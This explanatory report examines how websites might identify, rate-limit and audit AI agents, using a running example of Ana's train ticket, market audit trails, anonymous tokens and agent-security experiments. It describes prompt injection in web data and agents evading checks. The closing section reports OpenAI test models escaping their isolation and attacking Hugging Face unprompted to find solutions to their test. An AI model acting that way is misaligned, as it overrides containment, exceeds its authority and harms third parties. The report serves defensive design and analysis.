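Finally, two parties who collude can sign a false record. This is unlikely to matter for Ana's ticket, but it would matter if an outsider claimed that the railway and a favoured operator had secretly reserved all the cheap seats. A fingerprint of the record, lodged with a third party at the time, would then be better evidence than their receipts.

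### Does an audit trail need a blockchain?

When a task passes through several companies, each holds only its own part of the audit trail. *AIAuditTrack* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes joining the parts on a blockchain, a shared log that many computers copy and check so no single party can rewrite it unnoticed.

In one design, every AI system has an address on the blockchain and credentials from a central authority. When Ana starts an errand, the first agent obtains a task number and passes it to every agent or tool it calls. All of them write entries under that number. If the travel agent records a call to the fare agent but the fare agent records nothing, the mismatch is visible in the entries. An investigator can collect the entries for one task and map the calls between agents and tools.

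Each entry in the log has six fields: the caller, the system called, the task number, the type of action, a fingerprint of the interaction and the time. No field records the principal, her authority, the site's decision or the result. The first entry, which records the user's request, lists no sender. The log would help an investigator find the agents involved in buying Ana's ticket, but not establish what she had allowed them to do.

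Luo and colleagues tested a prototype on linear and branching scripted tasks. They made some participants stop, tamper with data or omit information, and tried four attacks on credentials, including forgery and reuse of a cancelled credential. The system scored 100 percent on all six measures. However, the paper doesn't report how many tasks it ran, and the scripts contained only failures the designers had thought of, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the system would perform against an inventive attacker.

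The load figure is an estimate rather than a measurement. It assumes that every daily user of DeepSeek or ChatGPT makes 100 requests a day, which comes to between about 25,000 and 139,000 entries per second. The estimate is compared with a peak of 15.5 million per second reported for a blockchain called Qubic, but the prototype uses a different blockchain, Sui. The estimate is also an average that ignores busy hours, and it allows one entry per request, while a single task can involve dozens of calls.

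The design still requires trust in a central body, since one authority approves the credentials and assigns the task numbers. When the system identifies a culprit, it also raises the risk rating of everyone who dealt with that culprit, directly or through others, with a smaller increase at each further step. A railway could get a higher risk rating for selling a ticket to a hijacked agent.

For Ana's purchase, signed receipts and an outside copy of the latest fingerprint would give most of the protection without a permanent shared log of which agents contacted which companies. A blockchain makes more sense if many rival firms must agree on one sequence of events and won't let one of themselves or an outsider keep the record. AIAuditTrack's best idea, the common task number, works just as well in ordinary logs.

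### What Wall Street's audit trail records

US securities markets already have a very large shared audit trail. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share indices briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. At the time, regulators had to combine trading data from several separate sources, which was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA reported that it was complete in July 2024.

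According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and brokers report where every order in US shares and listed options began, how it moved between firms, and whether anyone changed, cancelled or executed it. A central system links the identifiers each order received along the way into a single history.

The cancelled orders are important because traders can manipulate prices with orders they never intend to complete. An older system, still in use, covers only completed trades and so can't reveal such manipulation. Similarly, a railway that logs only ticket sales would have no record of an agent that held 140 seats and then released them.

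CNA reports that the SEC cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of orders known to be coming). FINRA (2026) told the SEC in June that it had long stressed that a consolidated trail is important to market integrity. FINRA has an interest here because its subsidiary runs the system, but no other source gives regulators order-level data across all the markets.

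### What it costs, and who pays

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was over $248 million, more than four times that estimate. Planners had allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times as many. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives roughly $1.60 per million events. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) sets aside $25.8 million for cloud hosting in the first quarter.

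Exchanges and FINRA pay one third of the bill, brokers acting for buyers pay another third, and brokers acting for sellers pay the rest. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier funding order in July 2025, and the system ran on reserves until the SEC approved the current model in March 2026. Opponents challenged that model within days.

Part of the dispute is about control. Brokers pay two thirds of the costs but have no vote on the committee that runs the system. FINRA has a vote but complains that four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, a statement from the brokers' trade association, SIFMA, traces both the cost overruns and what it calls "insular decision making" to flaws in the system's funding and governance. An audit trail for AI agents could easily have the same problem if sites or network companies designed it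 and operators paid for it.

### The fight over names

The CAT was originally going to hold customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. Critics called this mass surveillance of people who had done nothing wrong. One trade group argues that it violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. A class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all. In February 2026 the judge extended a pause in that case until July.

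The SEC dropped the requirement to report social security numbers in 2020. Its *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of US customers, on the grounds that a thief who broke into the database could use them to impersonate investors. In January 2026 the SEC let the database's operators delete the customer details already on file.

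In 2025 the SEC dropped customers' names from the system, leaving a code for each customer. Regulators can use the code to follow one person's trades across brokers, but must ask a broker for the name. The SEC's acting chairman said that the system could achieve its objectives without the names. The same arrangement would suit the record of Ana's purchase, which contains a customer number and leaves her name in a separate database. But the number doesn't make her anonymous, because someone who knows that she took train B on 4 December may be able to pick out her entry and then find every other trip under that number.

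On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and fund it with money from Congress. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data. The SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, so they would still bear the costs and would likely pass them on to brokers and investors. The SEC (2026) is accepting comments for 60 days after the proposal's official publication, and the present system continues until the SEC adopts a new rule.

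The CAT exists because one regulator could compel every exchange and broker to report in the same format. No authority has comparable power over all the sites that AI agents visit, so for now the record of Ana's errand will be split among different companies.

### How much to keep, and for how long

A record like the one for Ana's ticket takes up less than a kilobyte. But if a million people each send out an agent that makes 5,000 requests a day, the logs grow by up to five terabytes daily, not counting the pages the agents read. The railway can avoid most of this storage by keeping only hourly totals for each operator's timetable searches and recording all eight fields when the stakes are higher, as with a booking or a change of email address.

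Full logs also expose secrets. The operator's log may contain Ana's messages, including things she mentioned in passing, as well as instructions the company regards as its own know-how. A company's fare searches could reveal to a rival where its sales staff are travelling. The decision field is also risky, because an attacker who learns exactly which rule blocked a request can adjust the next one. The railway can keep the precise rule in its internal record and give a more general reason on the receipt. B.'s draft likewise advises developers to log as few identifiers as they can and to keep secrets out of public records.

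Keeping data for less time reduces both cost and exposure. The CAT originally had to keep its data for six years. *Declawing The CAT* (Brady, 2025) reports that the SEC cut this to five years and allowed options quotes to be deleted after one. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) reduced the general period to three years, as part of a package it expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year. The railway could sensibly keep a booking record until Ana can no longer dispute the payment, or longer if a law requires it. It could delete search totals after a few weeks.

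Deleting a record from a simple hash chain breaks verification, since nobody can recompute h(2) once record 2 is gone. The railway can instead fingerprint each record separately and chain the fingerprints. It can then delete Ana's record, keep its fingerprint and still verify the rest. It should also add a random value to each record before fingerprinting it and delete that value along with the record. Otherwise, someone could guess likely bookings and test each one against the fingerprint.

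### Who may look, and who does

Ana should be able to see every record of what an agent did in her name, without giving a reason. The operator needs the records of its own agents' requests to find faults, but not the rest of Ana's customer file. Outsiders such as the police, a regulator or another customer's lawyer should have to name a specific incident and present a court order where the law requires one. They should get only the entries relevant to that incident.

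The CAT's rules are stricter than this in one respect. Only regulators may use the central database, and only for regulatory work, which excludes private lawsuits and commercial use. The system also logs what its users do. Even so, the SEC asked in April what would stop an official from using it to monitor somebody out of personal or political hostility. The railway's staff could misuse a travel log in the same way, so each look at Ana's records should be logged, and someone outside the department should review those logs.

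A complete log is useless if nobody reads it in time, as Knight Capital found with its 97 unread emails. Nobody can read millions of entries a day, so software has to pick out the few that need attention, such as an email change followed by a purchase, and send them to a person who can suspend the agent. The railway can test this by having its staff make an improper booking through a test agent and timing how long it takes someone to call.

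## Can a site limit machines without knowing who they are?

A site can tie each allowance to one person or company so that an operator can't multiply its allowance. But an identifier that lets the railway count Ana's requests also lets it track her. At a Web Bot Auth meeting in November 2025, the security engineer Eric Rescorla said he didn't want to kill anonymous browsing. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), he asked the group to look for ways to protect sites from heavy traffic rather than to discriminate between particular bots.

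People who protect their privacy already get worse service. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, says visitors who use a private window or a VPN (a service that hides their network address) run into CAPTCHAs, block pages and demands for an email address. Mozilla argues that a site can stop bulk abuse without knowing names, as long as it knows that each visitor is within a limit tied to something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. The hard part is letting the railway rely on Ana's subscription to another service without learning that she has one.

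### How to sign a token without seeing it

The basic tool is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum described in 1982 as a way to make electronic cash untraceable. It is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature also appears on the page inside.

In the RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All results are remainders after division by *n* (written "mod n"). The issuer chooses the numbers so that raising a value to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original value.

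```
1. The agent picks a random token m and a random number r.
2. The agent sends      b = m · r^e               (mod n)
3. The issuer returns   b^d = m^d · r^(ed)
                            = m^d · r             (mod n)
4. The agent divides out r:   s = m^d             (mod n)
5. The site checks that       s^e = m             (mod n)
```

Suppose a toy key has *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, the token is 5, and the agent picks *r* = 2. The agent multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. The agent divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature by dividing 14³, or 2,744, by 33 and confirming that the remainder is the token, 5.

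The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. If the railway later shows it token 5 with signature 14, the issuer can't tell which customer they came from. The 7 could just as well have come from token 13 with *r* = 4, or from almost any other token with some other *r*, so more computing power wouldn't help.

Real keys have more than 600 digits. Real systems also scramble and pad the token before blinding it, since otherwise an agent with two signed tokens could multiply the signatures and get a valid signature for a third.

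### A hundred tokens a day

Suppose Ana's phone company acts as issuer and allows each customer 100 tokens a day. Her agent's software generates 100 random tokens and blinds each with a different *r*. Ana logs in, and the phone company signs the 100 blinded values and no more until the next day. The company knows who she is, but it enforces the limit when it signs, before any token reaches a website.

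The agent then attaches one token and its signature to each request. The railway checks the signature and looks for the token on a list of those it has already accepted. It refuses the request if the token is on the list; otherwise, it adds the token and answers. The railway could require five tokens for a fare search, which would give Ana twenty searches a day. An operator that wanted to send 5,000 ordinary requests would need tokens from 50 phone customers.

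The phone company can't read an expiry date inside a token that it signs blind, so it uses a new key every day. The railway accepts only tokens signed with the current key, so it can delete its list of spent tokens at midnight. If each site kept its own list, the agent could spend the same token once at every site. To prevent this, the agent has to include the site's domain in the token before blinding it, so that other sites refuse it.

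The scheme hides Ana only among the people whose tokens are signed with the same key. If the phone company gave her a key of her own, it could recognise every token she spent, so her software has to check that everyone else sees the same key. It should also collect tokens well before she needs them. If the phone company signs a token at 09:24:06 and the railway receives one at 09:24:07, the two companies could match them by time.

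Privacy Pass, a protocol from 2018, uses tokens of this kind on the web. Its developers wanted to spare users of Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses by relaying their traffic, from constant CAPTCHAs on sites behind Cloudflare. A user who solved one puzzle received several tokens for later visits. According to Mozilla, Apple now uses Privacy Pass for two of its privacy services, and Kagi uses it for private search. In these cases, a few parties agreed beforehand on who issues tokens and who accepts them.

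Tokens are harder to use on the open web because a site can see which issuer signed them. A token from a dating service or a political newspaper would reveal something about Ana, and the set of issuers she uses could identify her. Tokens are also hard to withdraw. An abuser's unspent tokens look like everybody else's, so the issuer has to cancel everyone's tokens or none.

### Letting the device vouch for its owner

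Two large companies tried to base admission on the visitor's hardware. With device attestation, a phone or computer can use keys and protected code built in by its manufacturer to prove to an outsider what software it is running.

Google's proposed Web Environment Integrity would have told sites which browser, operating system and device a visitor used. Mozilla objects that sites could then have accepted only approved browsers, making it nearly impossible to launch a new one. Google abandoned it in 2023 after a public outcry.

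Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, reveal much less. An Apple device proves that it is genuine and receives a limited batch of one-time tokens, which it can use without linking its visits together. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), an early draft by engineers from Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare, aimed to let a service enforce a policy without tracking anyone. In the launch demonstration described on Fastly's blog (Iyengar and Foote, *Private Access Tokens*), a user opened the Financial Times website without a CAPTCHA.

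Mozilla credits Apple's scheme with showing that anonymous rate limits work, but objects that a token also shows that the visitor accepts Apple's rules about software, and that wide adoption would tie access to the web to expensive hardware from a few vendors. The scheme protects privacy only if the party that checks the device and the party that issues the token don't collude, which is a risky assumption in a system anyone can join. Mozilla has an interest in the matter, because it competes with both companies' browsers and doesn't make phones. But its objection is especially strong for AI agents, since an agent on a rented server has no phone to check.

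### Private Access Control Tokens

Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Unlike Apple's similarly named tokens, PACT doesn't depend on any company's devices. In the design Mozilla has published, a token shows only that some organisation the site trusts has vouched for the visitor. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* goes further, describing the tokens as proof that a visitor is human or an authorised bot.

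That organisation is called an anchor, and any site that knows something scarce about its users can be one. Suppose Ana subscribes to a newspaper. The newspaper gives her browser a few endorsements, which are one-time tokens similar to those above. When her agent first visits the railway, it exchanges an endorsement for a credential that works only there. A moderator sets the limits and issues these credentials. The railway can be its own moderator or share one with other sites.

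| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper (anchor) | That it endorsed Ana | Where she uses the endorsement |
| Railway (moderator) | That one of its trusted anchors vouched for this visitor, and that the visitor is within the limit | Who she is, which anchor it was, her exact balance and her earlier visits |

The agent hides which anchor endorsed it by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the railway that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is "I hold an unused endorsement from one of the anchors on your list."

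The credential contains a balance that the railway can change but not read. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies one way to do this. Suppose the credential starts with 100 credits and a fare search uses five. The agent proves that it has at least five and hands over the credential, and the railway returns a new one with five fewer credits. The agent can't reuse the old balance, because the railway accepts each credential only once. The railway can return more credits to a visitor that behaves well, or end a visitor's access by returning no new credential.

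These exchanges have to happen one after another. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists this as an advantage over blind RSA, because a client can't use one credential for many requests at once. It also reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring such credits for limiting AI agents. Ana's agent would therefore have to open fifteen fares one at a time or spend the credits for all of them in one step.

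An agent can use PACT in two ways. It can present Ana's own credential, and the railway can't tell from the credential whether she or the agent is visiting. If the agent misbehaves, Ana loses her standing and may face CAPTCHAs on her next visit. Or the agent's operator can run an anchor and vouch for its agents, and the railway can decide whether to accept them. According to Schlesinger (2026), the people who sketched the design at a May workshop in London treated AI agents in browsers as ordinary user software and wanted the system to cover them.

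### What the designers haven't solved

The workshop's technical design is now called MoLE. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), who work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, published the first draft, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, on 6 July.

To keep the anchor hidden, the railway has to give everyone the same opening balance. If holders of a paid subscription got more than holders of a free email account, Ana's balance would reveal which one she has. In practice, everyone can start with only as much as the railway would grant for the weakest anchor it accepts.

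The railway also can't see which anchor keeps endorsing abusers. Mozilla suggests that each visitor supply an encrypted share of the anchor's identity, so that several servers could together compute an abuse rate for each anchor without learning about any one person. The section on this in the July draft is still a placeholder.

The cryptography also can't hide which anchor vouched for Ana if the railway trusts only one. Schlesinger and colleagues warn that a slow answer to the railway's challenge suggests the agent has just fetched its credential, which lets the railway connect the two steps. None of this cryptography hides an IP address or a distinctive browser.

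The proposal is at an early stage. A companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), still offers two kinds of endorsement and three kinds of credential. The IETF has opened a mailing list for MoLE, but in late August the architecture was still an individual draft without the backing of a working group. Mozilla says the whole system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

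The Privacy Pass group is developing a related method, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, according to the IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*. An agent gets a single credential that it can show a fixed number of times without making its visits linkable, so it doesn't have to collect, say, 100 separate tokens.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) adapts MoLE for crawlers and other bots. An anchor might endorse an operator after checking that it is a registered company or charging it 100 dollars, and the operator could then use that endorsement at many sites. To prevent an operator from collecting several credentials at one site, the scheme has the operator's software compute a value from the endorsement, the site's domain and the current period. The value is the same each time the operator applies to that site in that period, so the site can detect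 a second application. The value is different at other sites, so sites can't use it to link the operator's applications.

In the basic version, a site sees which anchor vouched for a bot and can set a higher limit for an anchor that specialises in heavy users, but it can't single out one of that anchor's bots. Rescorla and Barnes want this restriction because sites could otherwise block bots that serve the public. For example, housing sites might block a bot that checks for discrimination, and shops might block bots that compare prices. Their draft hasn't had much security analysis.

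### The case against PACT

The security blog ai.rud.is published the most detailed criticism shortly after the June announcement. The blogger accepts most of the cryptography but regards PACT as Web Environment Integrity under a new name, because a small group would again decide who counts as legitimate.

The blogger thinks the choice of issuers matters most in the design, and expects a few large companies to become the main ones. Google earns money from people it can identify, Microsoft sells identity services, and Cloudflare screens traffic and hosts AI agents. The designers answer that any site can become an anchor and that each moderator chooses which anchors to trust. Apple's scheme doesn't let sites make that choice.

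But an anchor is useful only if moderators accept it, and a railway that can't trace abuse to its source has good reason to accept only well-known anchors. Mozilla concedes that this could create a new kind of gatekeeper. The privacy rules add to the problem, since Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browser makers might hold back an anchor's endorsements until enough people have them. This would protect a small anchor's first users but make the anchor useless to them until then. The draft also acknowledges that large moderators have an advantage because they see more of each visitor's behaviour.

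The blogger's second worry is what he calls a ratchet. At first a token just saves its holder a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry tokens, those without them look more suspicious, and each site makes entry slightly harder for them. Eventually a visitor without a token can hardly get in anywhere, although nobody decided that. Mozilla replies that such a visitor would get a CAPTCHA or a login form, as happens today. This reply is weak because Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, and a site that believes this has little reason to keep CAPTCHAs as a way in. The blogger wants an explicit promise that sites will never penalise visitors for lacking a token, and an appeals process for anyone refused a token, but PACT as Mozilla describes it includes neither.

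Any valuable token that its owner can transfer will also attract black-market brokers, who can buy tokens from people or steal them from hacked computers. PACT limits the damage because each endorsement works only once and the resulting credential works with only one moderator. Schlesinger and colleagues give the remaining exposure as X × E, where X is the number of requests an abuser can make before losing a credential and E is the number of endorsements he holds. At 140 requests per credential, an abuser with 36 endorsements can make 5,040 requests, as many as he could make with 36 domains.

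So the protection depends on the price of an endorsement. If each one required a separate five-euro subscription, the abuser would pay 180 euros for 36, whereas free accounts might cost him almost nothing. The railway could cut the opening allowance to 20 requests, which would leave him with 720 in total, but Ana's agent would also start with 20.

The blogger expects farming to lead back to device attestation, because an issuer that limits tokens per person has to count them against something stable, and the chip in a phone is the obvious choice. That doesn't follow for a newspaper or a VPN company, which can count against its paying customers, but it is more plausible for free services. Moderators will also want to drop weak anchors, since the weakest one determines everyone's opening balance, and phone makers would be strong anchors. The design lets a phone maker act as an anchor and lets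 a site accept only phone makers.

Finally, the blogger lists legitimate visitors who may have no issuer to vouch for them: Tor users, the Internet Archive, researchers who scan the internet for security holes, RSS readers, and people with old computers or unusual browsers. PACT might help Tor users who have a subscription or an old account, by letting them skip CAPTCHAs while staying anonymous, but it wouldn't help those who have neither. An archive could register with an anchor for bots under Rescorla and Barnes's plan, but it would need reusable endorsements, since a crawler can't collect a new one for each of millions of sites. A small browser would have to add the new cryptography and its safeguards, or its users would arrive without tokens.

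### When one request does the damage

If an agent uses a single request to exploit a flaw in the booking system and copy the passenger list, the railway can only refuse to renew its credential under PACT. The railway would have nothing to enter in the audit record for the operator or the principal. The newspaper that endorsed the agent couldn't help, even under a court order, because the design prevents anyone from linking an endorsement to its later use. An IP address might still help investigators trace the attacker, but a careful attacker would have hidden it.

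Rescorla and Barnes accept this drawback. They write that their system supports neither lists of blocked bots nor audits of what a bot did, since both require knowing which bot it was. Cryptographers can build anonymous credentials that let a designated official identify the holder after a crime. But that official could identify any other holder too, and MoLE is meant to preserve privacy even when the participants collude.

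Anonymous credentials therefore suit the parts of the site where Ana doesn't need to log in. The railway could take 20 credits for each seat an agent holds and return them when the agent releases it, so an agent with 100 credits could hold only five seats at a time. Purchases and account changes identify Ana anyway, so the railway can ask for her delegation there.

### Testing for an AI model instead

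A site can also check what kind of software is visiting without identifying its owner. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose admitting a client if there is evidence that a language model is taking part in the interaction. They start from the idea behind CAPTCHAs, which is that requiring a person's attention deters mass abuse because attention is scarce. Requiring a language model could have a similar effect because running one costs money, while a simple script can submit junk almost for free.

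The first method is a reading test. A server takes a prepared text, fills in random names and values, and asks a question about the result. It knows the answer because it chose the values. In one example, a 624-word laboratory report mentions six substances in a confusing order, and the client has to say which of two receptors had the higher value on a certain measure.

Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5 percent. The best two scored 100 percent and the worst 85. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost two points because its safety filter blocked questions about food safety. Typical response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, and a question used 1,647 tokens on average (the word fragments AI companies bill by, not admission tokens). Of two simple scripts, one got 4 percent right and the other, which picked answers near the question's keywords, got 21 percent.

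That 21 percent is too high if a script can keep trying. With five independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69 percent, and each attempt takes three thousandths of a second. The site would have to limit attempts per visitor, which brings back the problem of counting visitors. Xu and Li suggest removing easy questions. They also note that the texts have to stay secret and change regularly, since a programmer who has seen enough of them could write a script to answer them.

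The second method is to observe visitors as they use the site. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a test shop, where the visitors had to put Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive or two computer mice in a cart. Twelve people made 72 of the visits, scripts 432 and AI agents 216. Four standard classifiers used 40 measurements, such as the number of clicks and the pauses between them, to tell the three groups apart. Xu and Li tested the classifiers on each task after training them on the other two. The test covered 600 visits, and every error involved a script or an agent.

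| Classifier | Scripts mistaken for agents (of 360) | Agents mistaken for scripts (of 216) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 46 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 7 |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 |

The average accuracy was 95.8 percent, even though some of the scripts were designed to imitate people or agents. Still, this is weak evidence that the system could control access to real sites. The test included only 24 human visits, all by the same four people. The tasks were new to the classifiers, but the scripts and agents were the same programs as in training, so the test hardly shows how the classifiers would handle a script written to fool them. Performance also varied a lot by task. All 47 of logistic regression's errors came from the task with the mice, where it mistook 39 percent of script visits for agent visits. Timing was among the most useful clues, yet Xu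 and Li consider the timing of requests unreliable because a programmer can easily change it.

Even a perfect test would show only that a model took part. Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent would pass. An attacker can also use a model to answer one question and then let a script do the rest. The site could prevent this only by repeating the test so often that it would hinder honest agents. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, a question costs about a sixth of a cent, which is negligible if one answer allows thousands of requests. A feed reader or price monitor that uses no AI model would fail the test, although it may burden the site far less than Ana's agent does.

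## Do the three conditions stop agents that misbehave?

The answer depends on how an agent goes wrong. It may be an outsider with no credentials. It may have valid credentials but bad instructions from its principal or operator, or good instructions but then read a web page that misleads it. Or it may never ask for admission, because it has found a way in that avoids the admission check. At the railway, these cases might look like this:

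| What goes wrong | Identity | Budget | Audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's agent asks for the passenger list | The railway refuses it for lack of a credential | Limits how often it can try | Shows the refused attempts |
| A tout tells his agent to hold every cheap seat | The agent gets in, but the railway can block the tout's account | Limits the seats he can hold | Gives the railway evidence against him |
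| Hidden text on a travel website tells Ana's agent to book the wrong train | No help, since the agent's credentials are genuine | Limits her loss to 120 euros | Helps to find the cause and other victims |
| An agent exploits a flaw to reach the booking database | No help, since the agent avoids the check | No help, since the agent avoids the counter | Helps if it also covers the database |

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure simulation

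In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how many attacks each of several checks stops. They simulated eight university-like organisations, each with a separate agent for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and dealing with outsiders.

Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks, each in five wordings, and ran each wording three times on each of five language models, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models read each trial and voted on whether the attack had failed. They began with no checks and then added four, one at a time. The identity check requires a signature made with the agent's own key. The trust check requires a certificate from an organisation that the recipient recognises. Attestation confirms that an agent is running its approved model, tools and standing instructions. Policy rules apply to each attempt to read or change a database.

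The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed.

| Attack | No checks | Identity only | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 |
| Different model secretly substituted | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent's standing instructions altered | 27 | 27 | 100 |
| Completed transaction submitted again | 15 | 13 | 75 |
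| Unauthorised change at another organisation | 15 | 19 | 71 |
| Agent told to exceed its role | 44 | 61 | 67 |
| Hidden instructions in data | 51 | 53 | 52 |
| Private data from two offices combined | 31 | 21 | 32 |
| Average of all 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 84 |

The outsider asked for a student's grade average. Without any checks, the only protection was the model's own refusal, which stopped the attack only 20 percent of the time. Once the system required a signature, the attack always failed. The design guarantees this result, because the software rejects unsigned requests before a model sees them.

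The identity check had almost no other effect. Across the ten other attacks that Nguyen and Husain measured at every stage, the average went from 42.1 to 42.4 percent. The check also accepts any key, including one an attacker just generated. Forged certificates failed reliably only when the recipient also checked who had issued them. Web Bot Auth has a similar gap with newly bought domains.

Attestation protects an honest operator from tampering but does little against a dishonest one. When someone altered an agent's standing instructions, its key and certificate stayed the same, but a fingerprint of the instructions no longer matched the approved one. Without attestation, a substituted model went undetected because it still did the job. However, the check relies on an accurate report from the computer that runs the agent. It also compares the agent with a setup that its own organisation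 approved, and a tout would approve his own instructions.

The policy rules can stop a credentialed agent from doing something it has no authority to do. In one run, an organisation's agent asked another organisation to mark a student as having graduated. Without the checks, the second organisation's agent saved the change. With them, the request passed the identity, trust and attestation checks, but a policy rule then blocked the change because the request came from another organisation. The rule didn't catch every such attack, since it applies only when the agent uses one database function.

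The closest thing to a budget in the experiment was a rule that the system could process each transaction only once. With that rule, 75 percent of repeated transactions failed, up from 15 percent, but the rule missed cases in which the model left out the transaction number. Another rule stopped the financial aid office from releasing more than one record at a time. It made no measurable difference because most models already refused to export records in bulk.

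None of the checks helped against prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in data. Two models never resisted the attack and another resisted it 93 percent of the time, so the choice of model mattered far more than the checks. Combining private data from two offices was also hard to prevent, because some legitimate tasks look exactly the same. The system only flags such requests in its log for someone to review. Nguyen and Husain treat changes of 10 to 25 points without a clear cause as noise, including the apparent improvement for agents told to exceed their role.

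The checks had little effect on speed or on honest tasks. Together they took about 174 microseconds per request, and the agents completed 92 percent of honest tasks with them and 91 percent without. The overall figure of 84 percent depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and would have been about 69 percent if half the trials had been prompt injections.

### A website with permissions for each agent

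In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) built a website where a user can give each of her agents different permissions. She assigns each agent a high, medium or low level of trust, and an authorisation server then issues the agent a secret key. In the paper's example, the key works for two hours at the highest level and five minutes at the lowest. The agent logs in with the key, and the website checks each request for data against the user's settings.

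The study included four tests, with five trials for each condition and trust level. Agents with the right key always logged in, and agents with a wrong key never did. A low-trust agent could read the user's email address but not her phone number. The server refused to give a key to an agent outside the approved group, or to give any agent its key twice. Sessions always ended on time.

Repeating the tests beyond five trials would add little, because ordinary software applies the same rule each time. If the process varied, five trials would be weak evidence, since a check that failed 45 percent of the time would still pass all five about once in twenty attempts. It is less clear whether an attacker could find a way around the rule, and Kim and Kim leave a formal proof to future work.

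The tests also didn't cover whether an agent uses its permissions well. The prototype lets a high-trust agent read the user's address and card details and make a mock purchase. If text on a web page led that agent to buy the wrong item, the agent's key would still be valid and its session would still end on time.

### What the experiments leave out

Both experiments ran in controlled settings. Kim and Kim put the agent, website and authorisation server on one supercomputer and used a single model. Nguyen and Husain ran all eight organisations inside one program, so no signature crossed a network. Their five models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Some models returned empty replies in the early runs, which may have distorted the "before" figures. Four of the five judges were also models under test.

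A more serious limitation is that the attackers followed a script. They didn't learn from refusals or attack the software that checked them. In the simulation, that software ran in the same process as the agents, which would be dangerous with a capable attacker. A small prototype can show that a check makes the right decision when an agent submits to it, but not how often real agents would avoid the check or whether anyone would respond to a warning in the log.

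### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. They attacked Hugging Face without being ordered to. According to OpenAI's technical report, they had inferred that it might hold solutions to their test.

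Identity checks were already in place, but the agents looked like customers because they used Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed on the internet. Identity was also weak inside OpenAI, where many research tasks shared one credential for a service that supplied software packages. Separate credentials would have helped trace actions to individual tasks, but they wouldn't have fixed the flaws that the agents exploited.

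A budget that strictly limited each account's requests might have delayed some of the more than 17,000 events that Hugging Face logged. But the agents had several accounts and also found ways to reach systems that should be closed to all customers. OpenAI could have capped the computation for each test, but a tight cap would have interfered with one purpose of the test, which was to find out what the models could do.

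The records were enough to reconstruct the attack but not to identify the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion. It doesn't name an operator, and the company didn't yet know which model the agents used. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

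OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. On 19 July its monitoring software flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files left by its agents and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the discovery through the cancelled credentials his favourite detail.

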